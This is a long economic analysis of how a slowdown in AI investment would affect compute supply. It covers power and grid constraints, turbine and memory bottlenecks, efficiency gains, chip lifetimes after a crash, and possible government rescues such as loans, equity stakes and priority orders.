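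Epoch AI expected American data centre capacity to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90. Ordinary internet services would use 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied developer might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, to one training run. That was only slightly more than the 6 gigawatts required, whereas the middle estimate for chips would have allowed a run more than four times as large as the trend implied. Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chip production.

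The researchers worried more about delays in supplying power than about its cost, which they didn't expect to be the problem. A long transmission line took ten years, connecting a new power station to the grid took five, and a transformer, the device that changes the voltage of the supply, took up to two. A gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt and took less than two years to build. The researchers calculated that paying for all its own power stations would add around 20% to a developer's hardware costs, or 40% by 2030.

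The study estimated what would be feasible if developers kept investing, so it can't show what would happen if they stopped. It also concerned the largest single training run, whereas deployment depends on the total supply. *Scaling Intelligence*, a later paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, does estimate the total. It finds more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible worldwide by 2030, with over 50 in the United States, well above the 30 that the earlier study allowed. But these figures are extrapolations of demand, and the paper doesn't model in detail whether suppliers could meet it.

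So far, power hasn't kept individual sites from growing. Amazon's site in New Carlisle now has nearly 40 times the power that Llama 3.1 needed in 2024. Epoch AI had expected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the first reached that size four years before then.

### Electricity in 2026

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA is more cautious about total demand. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. Their demand grew by 17% that year, and demand from those built for AI grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of about 108 gigawatts. Its 2025 forecast for 2030 was nearly the same. Companies have since announced far more spending, but the IEA thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections will prevent much faster growth this decade.

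The agency also has a "Headwinds Case", in which AI earns less than investors hoped and local constraints delay construction. High interest rates could have a similar effect. In the latest edition, this case diverges from the central forecast later than before because so much investment is already under way. The faster "Lift-Off Case" has moved closer to the central forecast in the near term because suppliers couldn't deliver the extra equipment it would require. In these projections, how well AI companies do financially makes little difference to electricity use for the next few years, but much more after that.

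Grid connections now take five to ten years in many places. By December 2024, companies in Texas had asked to connect 63 gigawatts of large new users, about three-quarters of it for data centres. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 gigawatts, although the state's demand has never exceeded 85 gigawatts. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could require 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these projects will never be built, and the IEA warns against treating queues as forecasts. But each request still takes up engineers' time, because the grid operator has to study how the connection would affect the rest of the system.

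A developer can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas, but turbines are scarce too. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The company planned to make about 20 gigawatts of turbines a year, so its backlog of 116 gigawatts is nearly six years of production. Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, puts the wait at about three years for Siemens Energy, which has a backlog of 69 gigawatts. Transformers take two to three years on average to be delivered.

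On-site plants also need spare generators, because an isolated site can't draw on other power stations when a generator fails. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30–70% more capacity than the load, so a 1-gigawatt data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. It would also need batteries, because demand from AI equipment can swing by more than half within a second. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

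Developers have other options, but few will help soon. Caterpillar, which makes engines, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, have received many orders for on-site power. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, data-centre operators have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. Other companies must build those reactors first.

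Data-centre construction is already running late. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) cites the research firm Currence, which found that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not started construction. Analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that, through 2028, American developers would have about a third less electricity than they would need to run the chips the bank expected manufacturers to sell. Inexperience may explain some of the delay, because companies that have never built a data centre are responsible for almost half of the planned American capacity.

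### Memory and packaging

The tightest bottleneck in chip production in 2026 has been high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor quickly enough to keep it busy. A leading AI system contained less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and should contain more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. As AI companies bought more, memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

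A new memory factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027. Analysts cited by the IEA think current production can support at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year. The agency's central forecast is that about 20 gigawatts will be added each year by 2030. So memory supply need not hold growth below that forecast, but it does prevent a sudden acceleration.

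Packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory and encloses them in a protective casing, was the main bottleneck in 2025. Epoch AI's 2024 study explains why packaging and memory run short before processors do. The 2 million H100 chips that Nvidia expected to ship in 2024 needed only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. TSMC could make more processors by diverting capacity from phone and laptop chips, but it had no comparable packaging capacity to divert. It planned to expand its packaging lines by 60% a year through 2026.

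Morgan Stanley's analysts nevertheless think manufacturers are making more chips than developers can house and power. Both shortages can exist at once, because a company with a finished site may be waiting for memory while another has chips on order and no electricity, and neither can easily use what the other has.

### Expensive power and missing power

AI companies can tolerate a high electricity price far better than a shortage. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost $0.53 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. If the site cost $40 billion and the owner writes that off evenly over five years, its annual capital cost is $8 billion. Doubling the electricity price would raise the combined annual cost of $8.53 billion by about 6%.

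Current figures change the result only slightly. With Epoch AI's electricity price of about $83 per megawatt-hour and the IEA's capital cost of $40–50 billion per gigawatt, doubling the power price adds 7–8% to the total cost. The example overstates annual capital costs by spreading them over five years, since buildings last much longer, but understates them by leaving out the return investors want.

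If the grid connection arrives a year late, the owner saves $0.53 billion on electricity, but $8 billion of capital produces nothing. That loss is 15 times the cost of doubling the power price. Developers can reduce it by ordering servers late, and Amazon typically buys them only a few months before a data centre opens. A delay then leaves mostly buildings and power equipment idle, but the company still loses the revenue expected from the site.

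Once the site is running, its owner would do better to keep operating than to shut down, even if electricity became much more expensive. If revenue just covers the $8.53 billion of yearly costs, this holds at any electricity price below $974 per megawatt-hour (8.53 billion divided by 8.76 million), or 16 times the original price, ignoring staff and upkeep. If a recession halved revenue, the limit would still be about $487, and few factories could survive prices that high.

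By the same standard, a developer could afford its own generators. In October 2025, Utility Dive reported an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American gas turbine orders, which GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, called "a practical illustration of where the market is today". At that price, 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts would cost $3.3–4.3 billion, or about a tenth of the cost of the data centre. A developer would be willing to pay that to open years sooner, but if delivery is set for 2031, it can't buy an earlier date unless another customer gives up a place in the queue.

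### How a recession would change supply

A recession would free some electricity and electricians for data centres. Factories use less electricity when their sales fall, and builders of offices and housing need fewer electricians. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so a 3% drop in other users' demand would free about 14 gigawatts, enough for roughly 14 of the largest data centres. Much of that power would be in the wrong place, since power freed by a closed steel mill in Ohio would be of little use to a data centre in Texas. Some developers could instead build at the mill and use its existing grid connection.

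Turbines might also become available. Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, told investors that data centres had taken so much turbine capacity that many other buyers had postponed their decisions. Those buyers would return if data-centre orders fell, but if they were short of money too, the surviving AI companies could get turbines sooner.

A mild fall in demand might not reduce construction. Suppose companies want to install 30 gigawatts of chips, but developers can power only 20. If a recession cut orders to 24 gigawatts, power would still be the limit and developers would still build 20. Orders would have to fall by more than a third before construction fell. This assumes that the companies that withdraw are the ones without power. Lenders might instead stop funding a financially weak developer that has an excellent grid connection, and another developer would need time and money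 to take over the site.

Bryant also mentions an argument that shortages help the industry by keeping companies from building more than customers will use. But the economist Paul Krugman argues in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* that the grid lacks the capacity to run all the data centres under construction, so a power shortage could itself end the investment boom and bring on a recession. Furman's estimates suggest that losing the build-out would not cause one by itself.

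How severe the power shortage is also depends on what investors expect. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who posts as John Q (2026), argues in *AI Electricity use* that AI uses little electricity now and would still use little after high but plausible growth, but that the growth that could justify AI companies' valuations would require a staggering amount. If a crash made investors lower their expectations, part of the shortage would disappear, because some of the expected demand comes from planned data centres that nobody would then want to build.

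The longer-term effect is the opposite, because suppliers who fear a slump invest less, which would reduce the supply of equipment years later. Turbine and memory makers have good reason to be cautious. Turbine makers cut thousands of jobs in the late 2010s after orders collapsed, and memory makers reduced investment sharply when prices fell in 2022 and 2023.

GE Vernova has already shown this caution during a boom. In October 2025 Strazik expected orders and reservations to approach 70 gigawatts by December, yet saw no justification for making more than 20 gigawatts a year. By August 2026 the company planned to reach 30 gigawatts a year in 2030, but an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas said the plan would depend on firm orders. If GE Vernova abandoned it, the world would get 10 gigawatts less new turbine capacity each year from 2030. Those turbines could have supplied 6 to 8 gigawatts of data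 centres a year if data centres had bought them all, allowing for the spare capacity that on-site power requires.

Existing orders would protect current production for a while. If customers cancelled a quarter of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts of orders, it would still have 87, or more than four years of work at 20 gigawatts a year. Demand showed no sign of falling by October, when *GE Vernova* (2026), a German market report, put the company's third-quarter orders at $29.3 billion, 96% more than a year earlier. In a recession, manufacturers are therefore more likely to cancel new factories than to idle existing ones.

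Memory would respond faster because prices change quickly and factories take only two years to build. Many new plants would be half built if a recession came in 2027. If manufacturers paused construction for a year and demand recovered in 2028, AI companies would face another shortage just as they wanted to expand again. AI companies could prevent this by paying for capacity in advance, but they would have to do so during the slump, when money was hardest to spare.

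### Whether AI companies could outbid everyone else

The usual reply is that AI companies would get whatever energy and materials are available because they can pay more than anyone else. The Asia Group (2026) argues in *AI & Data Centers* that chip makers' margins are large enough to absorb much higher prices for scarce inputs, and that governments might help them find alternative supplies. The $974 limit calculated above suggests that data centres could also outbid most other users of electricity.

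AI companies can outbid other electricity users most easily where AI is a small part of the market. Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the world's expected growth in electricity demand to 2030, which leaves plenty of power that AI companies could bid away from other users. In the United States, data centres may absorb nearly half of the new generating capacity that companies plan to build, according to Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, and the share is even higher around the largest sites. An AI company there would soon be bidding mainly against other AI companies, which would raise the price without adding any power.

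In a severe shortage, governments may ration energy instead of allocating it by price, and may put hospitals and home heating ahead of data centres. The IEA reports that some regions introduced emergency energy-saving measures in 2026, and Tverberg expects governments to prepare wider rationing. Some data centres would be easy to cut off because their owners had agreed to it. The IEA encourages grid operators to offer faster connections to users who accept interruptions when power is scarce. A few hours without power each year matter little to a training run that can pause and resume, but in a shortage lasting months, data centres with these contracts would lose a lot of compute.

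On-site gas plants avoid the grid but still depend on a pipeline. Oracle, the intended tenant of Project Jupiter in New Mexico, had to reassure investors in 2026 that the data centre was on schedule after problems with permits for its gas pipeline. Heinberg points out that these plants also compete with ordinary power stations for fuel, so they can raise other people's electricity bills.

Local opposition can also stop data centres that have funding. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion. People in Johor, a centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, protested over the industry's water use in February 2026, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The Asia Group expects hardship to worsen such conflicts, because spending on data centres looks worse to people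 who are struggling to pay for fuel and food. But a recession might also make some towns keener on construction jobs and tax revenue, so its net effect on local politics is uncertain.

Household electricity bills are the most likely cause of a national backlash. When Heinberg wrote in late 2025, American electricity prices had been rising more than twice as fast as the general cost of living, and he blamed data centres for most of the increase. The IEA, however, says a large new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs if the grid has spare capacity. If supply is tight, the utility has to build more, and its other customers may pay part of the cost. Allianz counted $18 billion in rate increase requests by American utilities in 2025.

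A contraction could make this worse if a developer went bankrupt after a utility had built lines and power stations for it, since the remaining customers would have to pay for the unused equipment. To prevent that, many grid operators now demand larger payments before they reserve a connection. The rule protects households, but a developer that loses its lender may also lose its place in the queue for electricity.

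## The case that efficiency gains would make up for lost investment

Shortages of money and electricity would matter less if each chip could do more AI work. The cost of a given task has fallen so quickly that some people expect efficiency to make up for much of the lost investment. The economist Tabarrok (2026) sums up the trend as "Smarter and cheaper." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2025).

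Efficiency gains come from better chips, better software and training methods, and smaller models that can do the work of larger ones. Most published figures combine all three. This makes it harder to use them to predict the effects of a contraction, because a company can update its software during a credit crunch but may be unable to buy new chips.

### How fast the cost is falling

The most detailed estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study for Epoch AI. It uses five benchmarks (standard tests) covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each date since 2023, it finds the lowest price of reaching a given score. That price fell by an average of 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price after a year would be about 8% of the original.

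According to a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold a year on games.

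The price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages, from a rate of 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then erode. If so, part of the 13-fold figure comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from chips doing more work.

The price customers pay per token has fallen much less. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that the price American businesses pay for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. At that pace, it would fall to about a third in a year. Token prices can fall more slowly than benchmark prices because customers often spend their savings on a newer model, or on one that writes more tokens before it answers.

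Some of the fall in AI prices might also reverse in a credit crunch. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so low prices may partly be a subsidy. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tunguz thought the cut was either an attempt to win customers or a real breakthrough in cost. A company that lost its funding would have to end any subsidy, though it would keep the savings from a breakthrough.

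### Which gains would survive a halt in spending

The gains from better chips go only to those who buy them. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by inflation-adjusted spending on them, and found that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Nearly all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use the chips' specified performance, and chips usually run slower in real work.

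Chips might become even cheaper in a slump, because Nvidia earns a high margin and could cut prices to keep customers. But memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a continued memory shortage would leave less room for discounts.

Newer chips are also better suited to running AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. To write each token, a chip must fetch much of the model from memory, so a chip with fast arithmetic may spend most of its time waiting. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore built an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines this index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute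 could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Most of that improvement came from newer chips, so it would stop if companies stopped buying them.

Better chips help more in a power shortage than in a credit crunch. In a benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, served about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older Hopper generation, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. A company that couldn't get a new grid connection could replace its Hopper chips and serve many more agents with the same electricity, but only if it had the money to buy the new chips.

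Better software, by contrast, can get more work out of chips that are already installed. An agent writing a program may send the model the same long instructions and files at every step. A server that stores the results of processing them doesn't have to process them again, and a data centre can adopt this method without buying anything. Better training methods cost more to adopt because they require training a new model, but even the largest training runs have used only a few percent of the world's compute.

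Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate this kind of gain. They found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition among the many companies hosting them should keep prices close to costs. After also removing the effect of falling hardware prices, they estimated a gain of about threefold a year.

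*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two others. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about fourfold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's number is for training models and Gundlach's is for running them. Multiplying Gundlach's threefold gain by the 1.5-fold gain from chips provides a better check. It gives 4.5-fold, close to the 4.7-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found for capabilities two years old, when early premiums should mostly have gone. The match may be partly luck, since the studies used different data, but threefold a year seems a reasonable estimate of what software contributes.

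The remaining way to save is to use a smaller or cheaper model. Tunguz calculates that the most expensive tier of models costs 13 times as much as the cheapest for about a fifth more intelligence. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that memory makers' shipments from 2025 to 2027 would support enough chips to run between 33 and 171 million agents at once with the most capable models, or billions with efficient open-weight ones.

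Open-weight models are especially likely to remain available after a crash, because anyone with a copy and suitable chips can keep using them even if the developer goes bankrupt. They are also good enough to replace leading models in much ordinary work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts them four months behind the best closed models, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. In 2025 Epoch AI found that even those small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind. Tabarrok thinks open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than these gaps suggest, because closed models are getting cheaper too.

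However, a customer can switch to a cheap model only once. If switching cuts the cost of a task to a thirteenth, the next saving has to come from a better small model, which someone has to pay to train.

### Why a crash would leave the chips running

Most AI chips would still be there after a crash. In a comment on Remmelt's LessWrong forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that a slowdown would mostly hurt cloud companies. They would have spent heavily on equipment that needs years of use to pay for itself, and their surplus equipment would make compute cheap for everyone else. Remmelt, who hopes a crash will weaken AI companies, called this a solid point. The price of compute might fall almost to the cost of energy and operations, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could cut their research and wait for investors to return.

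Epoch AI's figures suggest that prices could fall a long way without data centres closing. A one-gigawatt data centre has to earn $8.5 billion a year to break even, but only $0.9 billion of that covers running costs. Its owner would therefore keep it open even if revenue fell almost 90% below the break-even level.

Bankruptcy would change who owned the chips and how much revenue they had to earn. Suppose a neocloud bought an H100, Nvidia's leading Hopper-generation chip, for $26,000. To return 7% a year over a five-year life, the chip has to earn about $6,300 a year on top of its running costs. If the neocloud fails after two years and its creditors sell the chip for $6,000, the buyer needs only about $2,300 a year over the remaining three years for the same return. The buyer can rent it out for much less than the neocloud did and still make a profit, while the creditors bear the loss.

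Some chips would still stand idle, because a court case can delay a sale and a chip can't be used until the building for it is finished. AI developers might not benefit from the low prices at first either. Those with take-or-pay contracts would keep paying the old price until the contracts ended or the cloud company agreed to renegotiate.

The argument also depends on how long chips stay useful. Google assumes for accounting purposes that most of its servers last about six years, but the H100 provides some direct evidence. Nvidia released it in 2022, and the think tank IFP reports that its generation of chips, Hopper, still powers some of America's largest AI data centres. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, H100s were so scarce in 2026 that customers of the big cloud companies couldn't rely on getting one without a reservation.

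A chip can be well worth running even when it is a poor purchase. Buyers of new chips lost interest in the H100 long before its users did. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the H100 and the closely related H200 fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The price of a new H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

All of this evidence comes from a period of shortage, when there was demand for almost any working chip. In a slump an H100 would earn less. But owners usually retire a working chip because a newer one would make better use of the same space and electricity. If nobody can afford the newer chip, owners have less reason to remove the old one, so a halt in purchases would tend to lengthen the useful life of installed chips.

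### What two lean years would do

If the installed base is 1 after its latest year of 2.6-fold growth, it was 1/2.6, or 0.38, at the start of that year, and the year's purchases added 0.62. For the base to keep growing 2.6-fold a year, purchases would have to grow at the same rate, to 1.6 in the next year and 4.2 in the year after. Purchases have recently grown at close to that rate. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

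Software gains multiply the work that these chips can do. The table shows how much work they could do after two years, relative to 1 today, if software improves threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, or at half that rate. "Work" means tasks of today's standard, and the table ignores chip retirements.

| Purchases of compute | Installed base | Work, software improving 3-fold a year | Work, software improving 1.5-fold a year |
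|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing on trend | 6.8 | 61 | 15 |
| Stay at 0.62 a year | 2.2 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Halve to 0.31 a year | 1.6 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Stop | 1.0 | 9.0 | 2.3 |

Even if companies bought no more chips, the existing ones could do nine times as much work after two years at the current rate of software progress. Compared with today's output, efficiency would more than make up for the lost investment. But if chip purchases had stayed on trend, output would have grown 61-fold, so the world would have 85% less AI work than expected, the same shortfall as in chips. Software would have to improve 7.8-fold a year instead of threefold to close that gap. An investor who had paid for a share of 61-fold growth would be badly disappointed by ninefold growth, even though customers were getting far more AI than before.

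A fall in spending on chips would reduce purchases of compute by a smaller percentage, because each dollar buys more computing performance every year. If spending stayed flat and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the installed base of compute would reach about 3.3 times its current size in two years. If spending halved and stayed there, the base would reach 2.1 times its current size, almost as much as if purchases of compute had stayed flat.

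Allowing for retirements changes little, because most AI chips are new. If the base had grown 2.6-fold every year, 62% of it would be less than one year old and only about 2% would be more than four years old. If chips last six years, only that 2% would retire during a two-year halt. If they last only three years, 38% would retire, and the base would fall to 0.62 of its starting size. The real base is younger than this because it grew faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

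The loss looks larger when measured by the capacity to run AI agents. At the latest pace, that capacity would grow 21-fold in two years, though Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. If companies added only as much each year as they did in the past year, it would grow 2.6-fold. Raw compute would then be a third of its trend level, but agent capacity would be only an eighth, because the chips companies didn't add would have been the ones that run agents best.

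### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Greater efficiency may not reduce the number of chips that AI companies want. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this the Jevons effect. If an AI task needs a third as much compute but people run four times as many tasks, total demand for compute rises by a third.

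People seem likely to use more AI as it gets cheaper. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the scientific software firm CatalystNeuro, points out that much useful work needs only a fairly good model, applied thousands of times. Few people would pay a lawyer to check every old contract in a company's files, but having AI do it may be worthwhile at a few cents per contract. CatalystNeuro estimates that the price of a given level of AI fell about 30-fold in the past year, and expects customers to spend more on AI as a result.

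Demand outran supply in 2026, even though AI was getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits faster at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video service Sora as use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. GitHub, which hosts software projects, temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its coding assistant.

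This is strong evidence against the idea that efficiency makes the build-out unnecessary, but weaker evidence against the idea that efficiency would sustain AI through a contraction. A company that turns away customers may still be serving more of them than it did a year before. If a credit crunch stopped construction, the Jevons effect would leave many people wanting more AI than they could get, but it would also help keep existing chips busy.

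Tunguz doubts that falling prices fully explain the growth in use, because the best models have become more expensive. Google's token price for its flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. He thinks developers are relying on cheaper models to handle work that customers can't afford to do with the best ones. As long as cheaper models handle that work, total use of chips can keep growing. That growth would be less certain in a recession, since businesses might keep the money they save from cheaper AI instead of spending it on more AI.

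### Old abilities at a lower price

Roodman's figures track the price of scores that some model has already achieved. A company can now buy the abilities o3 had in 2025 for almost nothing, but the lower price doesn't give it abilities that o3 lacked. If investors stopped paying for larger training runs, today's abilities could keep getting cheaper for years while new ones arrived more slowly.

As models get cheaper, users can afford to let one work on a problem for longer, or have it make 50 attempts and keep the best. This works well when answers are easy to check, as with a program that can be tested. Otherwise, someone has to read the results. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article noted that its prices leave out retries, checking and human approval, and expected the full cost of a finished task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

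How much this matters depends on whether the concern is wider use of AI or the development of more capable models. Many businesses don't use the best models for most of their work. In Ramp's data, the leading models' share of use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Cheaper versions of existing abilities would be enough for these businesses to expand their use of AI considerably. They would help much less if a developer were trying to build a model that can do research no existing model can.

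### What efficiency research costs

To improve software, researchers have to think of new methods and use a lot of compute to test them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats research as a separate use of compute from training and inference. Nesov noted that AI companies can cut spending on training and research at short notice, so it may be among the first expenses cut when money runs out. Another commenter on Remmelt's post, Polar, described a possible feedback loop in which investors see slow progress and stop investing, developers cut costs, and progress slows further.

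Replying to Nesov, Remmelt suggested that cheap compute might help the researchers who remained. With less pressure to release products, they could try designs that need less compute and data. This is plausible, but unemployed researchers can't rent even cheap chips for long without a salary or grant. A well-funded company would be better placed to hire them and use the surplus compute.

Companies short of cash would also have good reason to protect research that lowers their costs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to serving customers, a method that reduced the compute per answer by a third would be worth about $1.6 billion a quarter. Anthropic could lower its bills where its contracts allowed, or serve 50% more customers with the same chips. A company would find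 it much easier to cut a speculative project with no use for several years than a research team that could find such a method.

Companies could also adopt methods that their competitors already use, which takes less research than inventing new ones. That might sustain efficiency gains for a year or two after research budgets fell. A longer slump would be more damaging, because companies would have fewer new methods left to copy.

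## The case that governments would keep AI growing

Governments could replace some of the money that private investors withdraw. People who expect this point out that many governments now treat AI as a matter of national security and international rivalry, chiefly between the United States and China. A government that believes it is in a race has a strong reason to keep domestic AI development going when credit is scarce.

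Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, told CNBC in 2026 that the leading AI developers would have to "go to the government and say, nationalise us, please", because of the liability they carry. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, applies the same reasoning to data-centre loans and thinks Washington will end up holding the risk. The title refers to the mortgage company that the US government took over in 2008. Some people who describe AI as a national asset, including executives at OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack, would benefit from a rescue.

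Analysts at J.P. Morgan reached a similar conclusion by adding up sources of finance. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that they expected $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years. They estimated that companies' own cash, shareholders and debt markets could supply all but $1.4 trillion, and labelled the remainder "Need for Alternative Capital/Government". The forecast assumed that the boom would continue, and a credit crunch would make the remainder larger.

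Opposition to a rescue comes from both sides of American politics. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) reports that two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, unveiled a nonbinding resolution against one on 28 October 2026. Two days later, *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026) urged Republicans to oppose a rescue too.

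### What governments could do, and what they have tried

The simplest way for a government to support AI is to buy AI services. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. If spent entirely on computing, the full $800 million would pay for a one-gigawatt data centre, at $8.5 billion a year, for about five weeks. The Pentagon could buy far more, since 5% of its budget of roughly $1 trillion would pay for almost six such data centres for a year. A government could also sign an offtake agreement, a promise to buy computing once a site opens. The developer could then borrow against that promise, as neoclouds already do with private contracts.

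Loans and guarantees make public money go further. Under American budget rules, an agency has to set aside only the loss it expects, not the whole loan. If it guarantees $100 billion of loans and expects to lose 5%, it needs $5 billion from Congress. In a crash, the expected loss might rise to 25%, and the same $5 billion would then support only $20 billion of loans.

So far, federal loans have gone to the power supply more than to computing. The government lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centres. In July 2026 the Energy Department finalised a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*).

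The Pentagon's lending arm, the Office of Strategic Capital, may soon support AI more directly. In September it was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, which works with Google and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The loan would strengthen American suppliers of data-centre parts rather than directly fund a data centre. The office can provide more than $200 billion over the next few years, but AI companies have to compete for it with mining companies, drone makers and others. In October it offered a conditional loan of $150 million to PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company, according to the press release *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* (2026). A month later it was considering a $15 billion loan to Hadrian to build defence factories, according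 to Faturechi and Davis's *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* (2026).

A company that already has too much debt may need new shareholders more than another loan. If higher interest rates limit a neocloud to borrowing $8.2 billion of the $10 billion it needs, a government could supply the other $1.8 billion in return for shares. The United States did this with the chip maker Intel in August 2025, taking almost 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. The Pentagon can also receive shares, or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), with some of its loans.

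AI companies already receive large tax breaks. A law passed in 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At the federal rate of 21%, buying $10 billion of servers cuts that year's tax bill by $2.1 billion, whereas the older method would spread the saving over several years. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) cites research by Matthew Gardner, a tax analyst, who found that four big tech companies avoided $51 billion of tax after that law passed. About forty states also offer tax breaks. Ramzanali gives the example of Missouri, where a data centre that creates 10 jobs and invests $25 million pays no state or local sales tax.

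Tax relief would help least in a recession, because a company without profits has little tax to avoid. It may also matter less to builders than politicians assume. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, modelled the finances of data-centre projects and found that the time needed to get power has more effect on where companies build than tax incentives or energy costs do.

Governments can shorten that wait by deciding who gets scarce supplies. The Defense Production Act, an American law from the Korean War, lets the president make suppliers fill defence orders first. The Biden administration used it for AI in 2023, but only to make developers report on their most powerful models. An order to a turbine maker could move a data centre ahead in a queue that stretches to 2031, though other customers would wait longer. In southern Ohio, the federal government already controls the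 power for a planned 10-gigawatt data centre. Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026), in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*, reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was helping decide which AI company would get it.

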